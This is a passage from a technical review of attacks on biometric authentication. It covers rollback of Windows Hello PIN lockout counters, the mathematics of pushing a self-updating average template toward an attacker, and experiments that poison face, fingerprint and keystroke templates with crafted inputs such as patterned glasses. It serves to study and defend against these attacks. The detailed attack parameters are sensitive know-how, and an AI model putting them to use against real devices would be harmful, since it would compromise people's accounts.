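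With such a design, a planted template would not open the victim's account by itself. The attacker's face would produce the attacker's key, which would not unlock the victim's sign-in data. An administrator could still try to record the victim's key the next time the victim signed in. Faces are also poor secrets, because a photograph may reveal many of the features the system uses to derive the key. The error-correcting code has to correct enough errors to accept the genuine user but not so many that it accepts a stranger, so the trade-off between false rejects and false accepts remains. ERNW expects that adopting this approach would require a massive overhaul of Windows Hello.

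### Restoring an old record

An attacker who can't read or forge a record may still be able to replace it with an older copy, which is called rollback. An integrity check can confirm that the system once wrote the record, but not that it is still current.

Suppose a company deletes a former employee's template from a shared computer, so that database R₁ becomes R₂. The system protects each version with a keyed checksum, or MAC, which nobody can compute without the secret key k:

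t₁ = MAC(k, R₁) and t₂ = MAC(k, R₂)

If the former employee kept copies of R₁ and t₁ and can write both back to the disk, the checksum will be correct and the computer will accept their face again. The same method could restore a poisoned template after its owner re-enrolled to remove it.

An administrator can write anything to the standard Windows Hello database, so they don't need rollback to attack it. Rollback becomes useful when isolation keeps the keys out of the attacker's reach but the encrypted records remain on a disk the attacker can write to.

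The usual defence is a counter that can only increase. Whenever the system changes the record, it raises the counter to a new value n and includes that value in the checksum, t = MAC(k, R, n). It later accepts the record only if n equals the counter's current value. After a disk failure, however, the system cannot tell legitimate restoration of an old template backup from an attack, so users may have to enrol again. An attacker who can stop the counter from increasing, or forge its reading, can still restore an old record.

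Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026), in *Hello Again*, managed both on commercially available laptops. They studied the lockout that limits PIN guesses and did not test face or fingerprint templates. By default, the TPM locks after 32 wrong PINs and then allows another attempt every ten minutes. In many PCs the TPM is a program inside the processor with no permanent memory of its own, so it encrypts its count of wrong guesses and saves it on a separate flash chip. An attacker can't read or edit this count, but can copy it and put it back later.

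Newer flash chips contain replay-protected counters to prevent this. The chip signs each counter reading with a secret key, and the processor uses the reading to check that the saved data is current. The researchers found that disturbing the voltage supply of chips from Winbond, a leading manufacturer, made them leak this key, which let an attacker forge any reading. AMD's controllers sent the command to increase the counter but never checked that it had worked, so a small device on the connection between the processor and the flash chip could block the command and leave the old data valid.

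Simply copying old data back worked on two AMD desktops whose flash chips lacked replay-protected counters. It failed on the AMD systems that had these counters and on every Intel system the researchers tested.

The researchers could keep guessing by repeatedly restoring the count. They needed at most 40 hours to find a four-digit Windows Hello PIN, compared with 69 days under the normal lockout. The longest possible search for a six-digit PIN protecting BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, fell from 19 years to 20 days. Both attacks require physical access to the computer.

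BSI's preference for long PINs still makes sense after this result, if the PIN is long enough and hard to guess. At the roughly four guesses a minute that Werling and colleagues achieved against Windows Hello, trying every six-digit PIN would take about 168 days, and every eight-digit PIN about 46 years. None of the companies they informed has committed to fixing the underlying flaws, but Microsoft has raised its recommended minimum to six digits. A longer PIN still slows the attacker after the lockout fails. Templates have no equivalent fallback, because a restored template could admit the person it describes at the first attempt.

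## How far an attacker can move a reference that updates itself

An attacker who can't write to the stored record may still be able to change it through the system's updates. How many inputs this takes depends on how the system weighs new samples against old ones and how many genuine inputs arrive in the meantime. When the reference is a simple average, both effects have exact formulas.

The theory comes from network security. An intrusion detector can average the feature vectors of ordinary web requests and raise an alarm when a new request lies too far from the average. In 2006, Nelson and Joseph worked out how many inputs an attacker needs to move such an average to a chosen point if the detector never discards old data. Kloft and Laskov's *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012) extended the analysis to detectors that do discard old data, and to attackers who supply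 only some of the inputs. Biggio and colleagues based their face-template attack on a shorter 2010 version of that paper, *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*. The analysis transferred easily because the detector and the averaging face matcher use the same distance rule.

### The best input at each step

Suppose the system accepts an input x when ‖x − m‖ ≤ r, and every accepted input updates the mean m. The attacker wants the system to accept a target t that starts outside the accepted region. The target is the attacker's own face in a biometric attack and a malicious request in a network attack. Let u be the unit vector pointing from the original mean towards t.

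Any accepted input has the form x = m + b, where b is no longer than r. If the new sample has weight 1/n in the average, the update gives

m′ = m + (x − m)/n = m + b/n

Only the part of b that points along u brings the mean closer to the target. That part is largest when b points straight at the target and has the full length r, so the best input is

x = m + r·u

The input that moves the mean furthest toward the target sits at the edge of the accepted region, on the line from the mean to the target. An input further out would move the mean more, but the system would reject it. Each update shifts the accepted region slightly, so the attacker can place the next input a little further out. The size of the largest step doesn't depend on where the attacker placed earlier inputs, so taking the largest step every time is also the best plan for the whole attack.

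Kloft and Laskov measure progress in units of the radius. If m₀ is the original mean,

D = (m − m₀)·u / r

If the target lies 3 radii from m₀, the system accepts it once D reaches 2, because the target is then on the edge of the acceptance region.

### Keeping old samples or discarding them

An infinite window keeps every past sample. If the reference starts with n genuine samples, the first attack input has weight 1/(n + 1), the second 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i attack inputs,

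D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The inequality holds because the sum is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n and n + i. Solving for i gives the attacker's minimum effort,

i ≥ n(e^D − 1)

which grows exponentially with the distance the mean has to travel.

A finite window keeps n fixed. In the simplest version, the system removes one sample's worth of the current mean whenever it adds a new sample. Every attack input then has the same weight, 1/n, and moves the mean by r/n, so

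D = i/n

With n = 100 and a target 3 radii away, the attacker needs 200 inputs against the finite window. Against the infinite window, the formula gives a lower bound of 639 inputs, and summing the individual steps gives 643.

| Distance to target, in radii | D needed | Inputs, finite window | Minimum inputs, infinite window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 20 | 23 |
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 172 |
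| 3 | 2 | 200 | 639 |
| 6 | 5 | 500 | 14,742 |

The infinite window gives strong protection against distant targets, but almost none when the target starts just outside the accepted region.

Real systems often discard an actual sample instead of a share of the mean. If they pick it at random, the expected progress is still i/n, because a randomly chosen sample lies on average at the mean. Kloft and Laskov treat discarding the oldest sample as a similar case, but it is worse for the defender. During the first n inputs, the system discards only genuine samples, which average to the original mean, whereas discarding a share of the current mean also removes some of the attacker's progress. With n = 100, the same attack reaches D = 2 after about 117 inputs instead of 200, and over a long attack the mean moves about twice as fast as i/n. The i/n formula therefore underestimates the attacker's progress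 against a system that drops its oldest samples.

### Adaptability against security

The slow response that protects an infinite window also delays legitimate learning. Suppose nobody is attacking, and a user's typing rhythm changes permanently but by little enough that the system still accepts it. A finite window of 100 samples takes 230 inputs to absorb 90% of the change. An infinite window that starts with 100 samples takes 900, and one that already holds 1,000 takes 9,000. The infinite window loses the ability to adjust, which was the reason for updating, so Kloft and Laskov don't find it very useful in practice.

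They suggest a large finite window as a compromise. A larger window increases the effort an attack takes, but it increases the time needed to learn a genuine change by the same factor, because both are proportional to the window size n.

A stricter update threshold forces the attacker to use more inputs. In these formulas, r is the radius for updating. Suppose it is 0.25 while the system unlocks within a distance of 1, as in the earlier example. To admit a target at distance 3, the mean still has to move by 2, but each attack input now moves it only a quarter as far, so D has to reach 8. With n = 100, that takes 800 inputs with a finite window and about 298,000 with an infinite one. However, when Giot and colleagues tested a strict threshold on typing data, it also kept out most of the genuine samples.

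For a matcher that uses the score 1/(1 + distance), an update threshold θ corresponds to a radius of 1/θ − 1. Biggio and colleagues state this correctly, but their printed formulas for the minimum number of inputs divide by θ instead of the radius. At θ = 0.8 the radius is 0.25, so the finite-window formula gives less than a third of the correct number.

### When genuine inputs pull the reference back

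So far the attacker has supplied every input. In a working system, genuine inputs arrive too, and they draw the mean back. Suppose each input comes from the attacker with probability v and from a genuine source otherwise, and that genuine inputs are centred on m₀. With a finite window, an attack input moves the mean forward by 1/n radii, while a genuine input moves it back by D/n on average. The expected change per input is

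[v − (1 − v)D] / n

This is positive while D is small and falls to zero when

D = v/(1 − v)

The expected progress approaches this ceiling but never passes it. After i inputs of both kinds, it is

E(D) = [1 − (1 − (1 − v)/n)ⁱ] · v/(1 − v)

If the attacker supplies 5% of the inputs, the ceiling is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, so the attacker cannot reach the target that required D = 2, however long the attack lasts. Kloft and Laskov checked the formula by simulating 500,000 inputs with v = 5% and a window of 100,000, and the simulated mean followed the predicted curve closely.

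Solving the formula for v gives the share of inputs the attacker needs, v ≥ D/(1 + D). For D = 2 this is two thirds, though at exactly two thirds the expected progress approaches 2 without reaching it. With an 80% share, about 350 inputs would be enough, about 280 of them from the attacker.

The ceiling applies to the average, so a lucky run of attack inputs could carry the mean further. Kloft and Laskov also derive a limit on this variation. For n = 100 and v = 5%, the standard deviation of D stays below 0.08, so D would have to be more than 24 standard deviations above its average to reach 2. A larger window reduces the variation and slows the approach to the ceiling, but doesn't change the ceiling. Even an infinite window has the same one, because the forward and backward pulls balance at the same point.

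All this assumes that attack inputs and genuine inputs are well mixed. An attacker who submits 200 of 4,000 inputs has a share of only 5%, but if those 200 arrive in a row, no genuine inputs pull the mean back, and with n = 100 it moves the full 2 radii. Someone alone with a colleague's phone for an evening could do this. A low monthly average therefore gives no protection if the attacker's share is high over a stretch about as long as the window.

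The formula also assumes that the system accepts every genuine input. In practice, as the mean moves away, the system begins to reject some genuine inputs, which then no longer pull the mean back. Once D exceeds 2, the accepted region no longer overlaps the original one, and the attack can continue unopposed. Kloft and Laskov therefore analyse a system that returns to a safe state whenever it rejects more than a given share, a, of genuine inputs. Operators can also use this rule as a practical defence.

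With this cap, the attacker benefits in two ways. Up to a share a of the genuine inputs stop pulling the mean back. The rejected inputs also tend to lie on the side away from the target, so those that remain can lean towards the target by as much as a. The two pulls then balance when

(1 − v)(1 − a)D = v + a(1 − v)

so the expected progress never exceeds

(v + a(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − a))

When a = 0, this equals the earlier ceiling. With v = 5%, a cap of 0.5% raises the ceiling only from 0.053 to 0.058, but a cap of 10% raises it to 0.17. The proof also requires genuine inputs to be spread symmetrically along the line to the target, so that a reset can't help the attacker by chance.

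For a distant target, the cap protects better than the formula suggests. Moving the mean by 2 radii would make the system reject almost every genuine input, so the cap would stop the attack long before that, even if the attacker supplied 90% of the inputs. But the system would need enough genuine inputs to measure how often it rejects them.

### Replacing the most similar sample

A system could also replace whichever stored sample is nearest to the new one, a rule that Kloft and Laskov call nearest-out. An attacker can still move the mean under this rule, although it looks safer because swapping two similar samples should barely move the mean. The attacker can choose an input that lies as far as possible, in the direction of the target, from the sample it will replace, so the attacker's progress depends on the size of the gaps between stored samples.

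Kloft and Laskov estimate these gaps by surrounding each of the n stored samples with a small ball of radius g and assuming that the small balls fill the accepted region. In d dimensions, volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so n·g^d ≈ r^d and

g ≈ r / n^(1/d)

With 100 stored samples, the gap between a new input and its nearest stored sample is 0.1r in 2 dimensions, 0.56r in 8 and 0.95r in 100. The samples cover a flat disc fairly densely, so a new input has a close neighbour. In 100 dimensions they are very sparse, so each swap moves the mean nearly as far as an input does under the plain finite window.

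This argument is rough because real gaps are neither round nor equal, but simulations supported it. Kloft and Laskov attacked references of 100 random samples in 2 to 100 dimensions, using 500 inputs each. The mean moved at a steady rate in every case, and faster in higher dimensions. The nearest-out rule resisted about as well as an infinite window in low dimensions, but was weaker than the plain finite window in the highest. That can happen because the discarded sample may lie on the far side of the mean from the target, so that a single swap covers more than one radius.

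Extra dimensions stop helping the attacker once they outnumber the stored samples, because the best attack input always lies in the space spanned by the n stored samples and the target direction. That space has at most n + 1 dimensions.

### The test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on a random sample of 2,950 web requests, drawn from about 145,000 recorded over ten days at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. They used Metasploit, a toolkit for testing network defences, to produce 69 malicious requests in 20 attack classes. The detector represented each request as a vector based on the three-byte sequences it contained and scaled all the vectors to the same length. Each vector had nearly 17 million dimensions, one for each possible sequence, but 250 dimensions captured 99% of the variation among the genuine requests.

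In the first test, the attacker supplied all the inputs to a detector that held 250 requests and used the nearest-out rule. The researchers set the radius so that 0.1% of the stored requests would raise a false alarm. They took one malicious request from each class and fed in poisoned requests until the detector accepted the malicious one. This required overwriting between 2% and 35% of the stored requests, or roughly 5 to 88.

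The mean again moved at a steady rate, but only about half as fast as i/n. Kloft and Laskov attribute the slower rate to the approximations they needed to build real requests, since an attacker can't turn every ideal feature vector into a valid string of bytes.

The attacks needed so few inputs because the malicious requests started close to the accepted region. With a reference of 1,000 requests, the mean had to move only 0.058 radii to admit the nearest class and 0.179 radii to admit the farthest. An infinite window would hardly have helped at these distances, even though it makes the attacker's effort grow exponentially with distance, which is the most reassuring part of the theory. To move the mean 0.179 radii, the attacker needs inputs equal to 17.9% of the stored samples with a finite window and 19.6% with an infinite one.

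The limit on the attacker's share was more useful. Kloft and Laskov calculated the critical share, D/(1 + D), for each of the 20 classes. It ranged from 5.5% to 15.2% and was above 13% for 15 of them. They then simulated attacks on a detector with the plain finite window.

| Attack class | D needed | Critical share | Share that failed | Share that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest (ALT-N WebAdmin) | 0.058 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
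| Farthest (IIS 5.0 WebDAV) | 0.179 | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

For both classes, the formula correctly predicted the boundary between failed and successful attacks. These were only two of the 20 classes, but they were the easiest and the hardest for the attacker. All the genuine traffic came from one institute.

Kloft and Laskov argue that supplying that share of the traffic would be prohibitively expensive at a highly visible site. At a quiet site that receives 1,000 genuine requests a day, 180 extra requests a day would be enough even for the hardest class. A personal device receives far fewer genuine inputs, so a ceiling based on the attacker's share protects it only if the attacker rarely has access.

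### What changes when genuine behaviour drifts

The formulas assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, the radius and the current reference. Kloft and Laskov consider this realistic for network traffic, because anyone who can observe the same traffic can compute roughly the same average. If the attacker knows less, the attack is slower and the limits still hold.

The formulas also assume a clean starting reference and a fixed radius. They don't cover the traditional self-update algorithm that Orrù describes, because it re-estimates its threshold after adding new samples. Kloft and Laskov warn that a self-updating radius would give the attacker something else to poison.

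The assumption most at odds with a self-updating system is that genuine inputs stay centred on a fixed mean, since designers add updates precisely because genuine behaviour changes. If the centre of the genuine inputs has moved M radii towards the target, and the system has caught up with the change, the balance becomes

D = M + v/(1 − v)

The ceiling then limits how far the attacker can push the reference beyond the genuine user, but not where the reference ends up. An attacker with 5% of the inputs still adds only 0.053 radii, but that may be enough if the user's own drift has already covered most of the distance to the target. With faces, this would take an unlucky resemblance. It is easier to imagine in web traffic, where the hardest malicious request in the test was less than a fifth of a radius outside the accepted region.

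Rapid drift also raises the attacker's share of accepted inputs. If users change faster than the reference and the system rejects half of their inputs, an attacker who submits 5% of all inputs supplies 9.5% of the accepted ones. The ceiling doubles to about 0.105. A cap on false alarms is then harder to apply, because a user who has changed triggers it just as an attack does. Returning to the earlier reference would undo updates that the user needs.

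The limit on the attacker's share can also fail without any drift. If a monitored system supplies all the data for its own baseline, v = 1 and v/(1 − v) has no finite value.

More recent work avoids this runaway by restricting the attacker's inputs to a fixed region. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) computes worst-case limits on the average squared error of an estimated mean. As in Kloft and Laskov's model, each input has a fixed probability of coming from the attacker, who can react to every update. But each poisoned input must lie within a set distance of the true mean, however far the estimate has moved.

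If that distance is r, the attacker can shift the expected mean by at most v radii. At v = 5% the limit is 0.05 radii, close to the moving region's 0.053. At v = 1 the limit is one radius, whereas the moving region has no limit, so even an attacker who supplies all the data can't move the expected mean to a target 3 radii away. To enforce such a region, a designer needs a trustworthy estimate of the true mean that doesn't come from the updated reference. When genuine behaviour drifts, that estimate also goes out of date, and somebody has to renew it by a route the attacker can't use.

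## Experiments on poisoning face and fingerprint templates

The formulas for moving a mean assume that an attacker can place each input at an exact point in feature space. But an attacker in front of a camera controls only the image, and the matcher's feature extraction determines the image's position in that space. Since 2012, a few experiments have tested whether attackers can steer a template under this restriction.

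### The first poisoned face templates

Biggio and colleagues took 60 webcam photos of each of 40 people, in two sessions about two weeks apart, with varying lighting and expressions. Their matcher used principal component analysis, an older method that describes each face as a weighted sum of typical patterns of light and dark. For each person, they used ten images to form the template, ten to set the thresholds and 40 to test the system. They set the unlocking threshold to accept about 1% of other people's images.

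This matcher suits an attacker because, for any point in feature space, the attacker can compute a matching face image and, in principle, print it. Biggio and colleagues also gave the attacker full knowledge of the features, the victim's template, the update rule and both thresholds. They simulated the best sequence of fake faces for all 1,560 possible pairs of attacker and victim. No genuine images reached the system during an attack.

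With a finite window, most attacks needed 10 to 20 fakes to replace the victim's mean with the attacker's. After five fakes, the attacker acceptance rate had already risen from about 1% to between 10% and 20%, while the system still accepted the victim almost as often as before. After ten, the attacker acceptance rate approached 50% for most victims. The system then accepted the victim much less often, and it accepted the attacker's face more readily than the victim's. An attacker who stops after five fakes therefore gets a modest chance of entry, and the victim has little reason to notice.

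An infinite window slowed the attack, as the theory predicts. With ten enrolled images, a replacement that takes 20 fakes under a finite window takes at least 64 under an infinite one. But the attacker's acceptance rate still rose significantly within the first few fakes, because the two windows give early inputs almost the same weight. When the researchers enrolled only five images per person, the attack reached almost the same acceptance rates with half as many fakes.

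The strict update threshold kept genuine images out of most of the templates, so the system lost most of the benefit of updating. The threshold still did not stop the fakes, because the attacker knew its value and placed each fake exactly at it.

The matcher was weak even by the standards of its time. Before any attack, it accepted several of its genuine users less than half the time. The experiment is good evidence that the mechanism works on images, but its percentages are a poor guide to modern face recognition.

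### Attackers who don't know the template

The same group soon relaxed the demanding assumption that the attacker has full knowledge of the victim's template. *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013) found that the attack could also succeed when the attacker knows less, against other matchers, and against systems that store several templates per person.

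*Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) illustrates the attack with one attacker and one victim. The victim's template was the average of the last five images that had passed the update threshold. In the limited-knowledge version, the attacker had never seen the template but had a photograph of the victim, like those people post on social networks. The photograph was similar enough to the template to pass the same threshold. This attacker needed more fake images than one with full knowledge. In both versions, the system already accepted the attacker at a high rate after half of the fakes. *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Russu, 2017) reports a similar comparison, in which extra fakes made up for the missing knowledge.

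The attacker's photograph in the 2013 study was unusually good because, according to Lovisotto and colleagues, it was the test image closest to the victim's mean. A real attacker would need several photographs of the victim to choose from, and would have no template to compare them with.

The victim also lost access quickly. Lovisotto and colleagues cite results in which the system rejected the victim more than 40% of the time after five accepted fakes and more than 90% after ten. With a window of five images, the fifth fake replaces the last genuine one, so the template consists entirely of fakes, although the early ones still resemble the victim. Roli and colleagues suggest storing several templates per person to reduce this side effect. This would help the victim keep access, but it would also make the attack harder to notice.

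### Locking out the owner of a fingerprint

Some attackers aim to lock out the victim. In *LOPA*, Xue, He and colleagues (2020) attacked a fingerprint system that updates its own templates. Such systems usually compare minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits, and store them as a table of numbers. The researchers applied small linear transformations to the victim's table to produce a series of slightly altered prints, then submitted them to the system. Each one changed the template a little, until the real finger no longer matched. Across the targeted fingers, the average acceptance rate for the genuine user fell by 42.86%. The average matching score and the number of matching minutiae also fell.

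A lockout is easier to achieve than an impersonation because the template only has to move away from the victim's finger, in any direction. The attacker still needs the victim's template as a starting point and a way to present altered prints to the system. On a phone this is a lot of work for little gain, since the owner can enter the passcode and enrol the finger again. A lockout would do more damage where people have to re-enrol in front of an official.

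### Deep networks and a single photograph

Deep neural networks have since replaced principal component analysis in face recognition. They are far more accurate, and an attacker can't simply run them backwards to get an image for a chosen point. In *Fishy Faces*, Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues (2018) were the first to poison a login system built on such a network. The system used FaceNet to extract features and a separate classifier to compare them. Adding one crafted image to the classifier's training data raised the system's error rate above 50% in the most successful cases. However, the researchers put the image directly into the training data, so it did not have to pass an update check.

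Lovisotto and colleagues made their attacker do that. Their experiment, the most thorough so far, covers three networks (FaceNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50) and three matchers. The mean matcher compares a new image with the average of the stored ones, and the nearest-sample matcher compares it with the most similar stored image. The third, a one-class support vector machine, fits a boundary around the stored images and accepts what falls inside. All three matchers kept every accepted image (an infinite window) and used the same threshold for unlocking and updating.

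The researchers used photographs of 500 people from a public collection. They set the thresholds with 100 people, split the other 400 into attackers and victims, and drew 1,000 attacker-victim pairs at random. Each victim enrolled with ten images. The attacker knew the network, the type of matcher and the threshold, but not the template. The attacker also had one photograph of the victim that was not among the enrolled images. It only had to be good enough for the system to accept it.

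The attacker produced the intermediate faces by wearing glasses with a coloured pattern on the frame, which shifted their face part of the way towards the victim's in feature space. Each step needed a new pair. If the system accepted at least half of the images of the attacker wearing a pair, the researchers added one of the accepted images to the template. They counted the whole attack as a success once the system accepted at least half of the images of the attacker without glasses.

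The attacker didn't know where the accepted region ended, so the system could reject an attempt with a pair of glasses. To reduce rejections, the attacker first practised on ten other pairs of people and learned how strong the effect usually had to be. The system then accepted 79% to 83% of attempts, depending on the network. The table gives the share of the 1,000 attacks that had succeeded after 1, 3 and 10 attempts, counting rejected attempts.

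| Matcher | FaceNet | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 1%, 9%, 77% | 4%, 19%, 85% | 2%, 20%, 97% |
| Nearest sample | 40%, 93%, 95% | 61%, 98%, 100% | 38%, 95%, 96% |
| One-class support vector machine | 6%, 35%, 81% | 9%, 42%, 94% | 9%, 54%, 87% |

Most attacks on every system succeeded within ten attempts. The choice of matcher mattered more than the choice of network, especially in the first three attempts.

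### Why the nearest-sample matcher is the weakest

The nearest-sample matcher accepts anything within distance r of any stored image, so its accepted region is a cluster of overlapping balls of radius r, one around each image. A fake at the edge of the region adds a ball centred there, which extends the region by r towards the attacker. The next fake can extend it by r again, however many genuine images the system holds. After two accepted fakes, the system let in more than 90% of the attacker's own images on average.

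With the mean matcher, the ten genuine images dilute each fake, so ten fakes can move the mean by at most

1/11 + 1/12 + … + 1/20 ≈ 0.67 radii

An attacker can therefore succeed within ten attempts only if their face starts within about 1.67 radii of the victim's mean. Since 77% of the attacks on FaceNet's mean matcher succeeded, at least 77% of these randomly chosen pairs must have started that close. The infinite window gave little protection at these short distances, as with the malicious web requests.

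Some systems give recent images more weight so that the template follows changes in the user more quickly. When Lovisotto and colleagues did this, the attack's success rate after three attempts against FaceNet's mean matcher rose from 9% to 55%, and its success rate after one attempt against the nearest-sample matcher rose from 40% to 86%. The support vector machine also became easier to poison in the first three attempts, but success after ten attempts fell from 81% to 73% with FaceNet, and the other two networks showed the same pattern.

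### Why the victim notices so little

The victim in the 2013 study soon couldn't log in, but in the 2020 experiment the victim's false reject rate hardly changed. Lovisotto and colleagues attribute the difference to their victims enrolling with ten images instead of five and their system never discarding any.

With the nearest-sample matcher, adding a fake creates a new ball but removes none of the old ones. The system still accepts every genuine image it accepted before, so the false reject rate can't rise.

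The mean does move away from the victim, but usually not far enough to matter. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, most of the ordinary variation in a person's images lies at nearly right angles to the direction of the attack. Suppose a genuine image starts 0.7 radii from the mean, and the mean then moves 0.67 radii at a right angle to it. By Pythagoras, the new distance is

√(0.7² + 0.67²) ≈ 0.97 radii

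and the system still accepts the image. Images that were already near the limit will fail, but the owner of a phone is used to an occasional failure.

The false accept rate for other people also barely changed, though the support vector machine accepted slightly more of them. Lovisotto and colleagues suggest that its simple boundary couldn't fit closely around the fakes, so it enclosed extra space.

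### Unknown networks and unknown templates

In the experiments so far, the attacker had a copy of the network. A copy may be hard to get for a commercial product, so Lovisotto and colleagues also designed the glasses on one network and used them against another. They added a fourth network, a version of FaceNet trained on different photographs.

The success rate after ten attempts fell to between 5% and 30%, depending on the pair of networks and the matcher, and averaged about 14%. A shared architecture helped the attack in only one direction. Glasses designed on the original FaceNet worked on the retrained version in 22% to 27% of cases, compared with 9% to 14% in the reverse direction. The researchers could infer little about a network's resistance to the attack from its accuracy.

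In 85% of the pairs, the attack failed because the system never accepted the attacker's glasses. In another 2%, it accepted some fakes, but too few to complete the attack within ten attempts. Getting the first fake accepted is therefore the hard part of poisoning an unfamiliar system, and an attacker who manages that will usually succeed. A system that is good at rejecting disguised faces gets most of its protection against poisoned updates from that ability.

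Even these lower figures may slightly overstate the attacker's success, because the practice runs on ten other pairs took place on the target system, where the attacker could learn its typical limits without knowing its network. However, Lovisotto and colleagues did not try the known methods for making such disguises work across several networks, which might have raised the figures.

Recent work has made it easier to learn a hidden template. In *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026) recovered templates, even encrypted ones, using only the system's accept and reject decisions. They then turned the recovered templates into face images that passed the check more than 98% of the time. *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (2026) combined a similar attack with a generative model of faces and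 cut the number of queries by over 80%.

This method lets an attacker who can send a remote service large numbers of digital samples gain the full knowledge that Biggio and colleagues assumed in 2012. A phone that asks for a passcode after five failures would stop the attack almost at once. An attacker who has recovered a working image of the victim's face has less need to poison the template, because the image already gives access to the service.

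### How close the tests come to a real phone

None of these face experiments put a disguised person in front of a camera. Biggio and colleagues computed their fakes, and Lovisotto and colleagues used software to draw the glasses onto existing photographs. Lovisotto and colleagues chose patterns that a colour printer could reproduce, and earlier researchers had fooled face recognition with real printed frames. But an impersonator only has to get close enough to the victim, whereas a poisoner has to land just inside the edge of the accepted region, and small changes in light or angle could make the poisoner miss. Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that their attack needs finer control and suggest that an attacker could first test each pair of glasses on photographs of their own face.

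The experiments didn't include liveness tests either. Glasses should do better on these tests than the printed faces of 2012, because a living person is wearing them. But they would still have to work on different sensors. According to Apple, Face ID projects thousands of infrared dots to build a depth map, also takes an infrared image, and randomizes the order of the captures to resist spoofing. A coloured ink pattern designed for an ordinary camera may look quite different in infrared, and it adds nothing to a depth map. Nobody has shown that the attack works on such a system.

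The thresholds were also much looser than a phone's. Lovisotto and colleagues set theirs at the equal error rate, which ran from 0.9% to 3.0%, so the systems accepted about one to three strangers in a hundred. Face ID's published rate is below one in a million. A stricter threshold shrinks the acceptance radius, so the attacker starts more radii away. Suppose an attacker's face starts 1.5 radii from a mean of ten images. With an infinite window, the attacker would need seven perfectly placed fakes. If the designer halves the radius, the same face is 3 radii away and the attacker needs 68. The looser thresholds are probably the most important reason not to apply the success rates to commercial phones. A stricter threshold would help much less with a nearest-sample matcher, which measures distance from the closest stored image. In the same example, halving the radius would raise the number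 of fakes only from one to two.

Apple's update rule also differs. Lovisotto and colleagues describe their infinite window as similar to Face ID's, but Apple's phones keep each new capture for only a limited number of matches. A fake capture would expire too, so the attacker would have to return before then to keep access. Apple's *FaceID Security Guide* says the phone also discards captures from the passcode route if the user stops matching them. The attacker's backdoor would therefore be less permanent than in the experiment, although each successful visit might supply a fresh capture of the attacker's face.

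Finally, only the attackers used the system during the attacks. The owner of a real phone unlocks it many times a day, and some of those captures would enter the template between the attacker's attempts. They would pull the reference back or dilute the fakes with the mean matcher, but would make no difference with a nearest-sample matcher that never discards samples.

The experiments show that several common designs for matching and updating templates are easy to poison once the system accepts crafted faces, but not that anyone could do this to a current phone with printed glasses.

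### Corruption without an attacker

A system can also add the wrong person's data to a template by accident, when a colleague or relative tries the device and happens to pass. Giot and colleagues measured this with typing rhythm, in the same experiment that showed the drawback of a strict update threshold. Everyone typed the same password, so other people's ordinary samples could serve as impostor attempts. For each user and session, the system received all 50 genuine samples and enough impostor samples to make up 30% to 80% of the total. At 80%, there were 200 impostor samples.

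The system kept two references for each user. One dropped its oldest sample whenever it added a new one, and the other kept every sample. Each new sample had to match the two references on average.

With the looser update threshold, the inclusion rate for impostor samples stayed below 10% as long as impostors made no more than half of the attempts. At an even split, fewer than five impostor samples entered the reference per session, compared with at least 37 genuine ones. When impostors made 80% of the attempts, the inclusion rate grew from session to session, but the system still made fewer errors than one with a strict threshold or one that never updated, because the benefit of learning from genuine samples outweighed the damage from impostor samples.

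In a second dataset, with 100 people and five sessions, error rates under the looser threshold fell over time at every share of impostors. Accidental corruption therefore seems to be a minor problem for typing systems, although the equal error rate would barely change if one user's reference came to accept a particular colleague.

Ordinary impostors probably do less harm than a deliberate attacker, whose samples all pull the reference in the same direction, because each impostor differs from the user in a different way and their effects partly cancel out. Giot and colleagues describe a deliberate attack from 2012, in which Wang, Serwadda and others generated artificial keystrokes that began close to the user's rhythm and gradually changed towards a chosen target. Researchers call this frog-boiling, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice slowly warming water. The attack raised the equal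 error rates of the tested systems from 9.9–18.9% to 19.1–63.6%.

Giot and colleagues thought these results overstated the danger because the tested systems learned from every input they accepted, whereas better designs apply a separate threshold for updates. This criticism is less convincing now because commercial systems generally came to use a single threshold for both acceptance and updates.

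### Little new evidence since 2020

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers seem to have published few, if any, new attacks on self-updating templates for faces, voices, typing or continuous authentication, which checks the user throughout a session. Much of the related recent work either mentions the risk without testing it or attacks a different part of the system.

*Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* belongs to the first group. It names frog-boiling as a main threat to typing systems that adapt, and its design penalises updates that stray too far from a fixed starting point. But the evaluation used only impostors who made no attempt to imitate or mislead, so it can't show whether the penalty works against frog-boiling. *Your signature is your password* (2020), which proposed a login based on touchscreen signatures, also warned that an attacker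 could gradually take over its templates, but did not test this. *LABBA* (2026), a behavioural login system that uses a language model, lists five kinds of attack in its threat model, from imitation and replay to manipulation of the language model, but does not include poisoned updates.

Voice researchers have studied poisoning more actively, but with different attacks. *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems* (2025) simulates an attacker who replaces audio files in users' directories, which requires write access to the stored data. In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025), the attacker poisons the network's training data so that hidden sounds later make it accept the wrong speaker. Neither attack depends on the system updating a user's template.

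The measured success rates for poisoned updates come mainly from a few experiments published between 2012 and 2020. Face recognition networks and liveness tests have changed since then, and it is not known how well the attack would work against current ones.

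## Defences against poisoned updates and how they have fared

A defence against poisoned updates has to distinguish an attacker's samples from genuine changes in the user's appearance. A user who grows a beard and an attacker who wears patterned glasses both repeatedly present faces that differ from the template. A defence can therefore fail by accepting the attacker's samples or by blocking legitimate updates. A convincing test measures both errors and uses an attacker who knows how the defence works.

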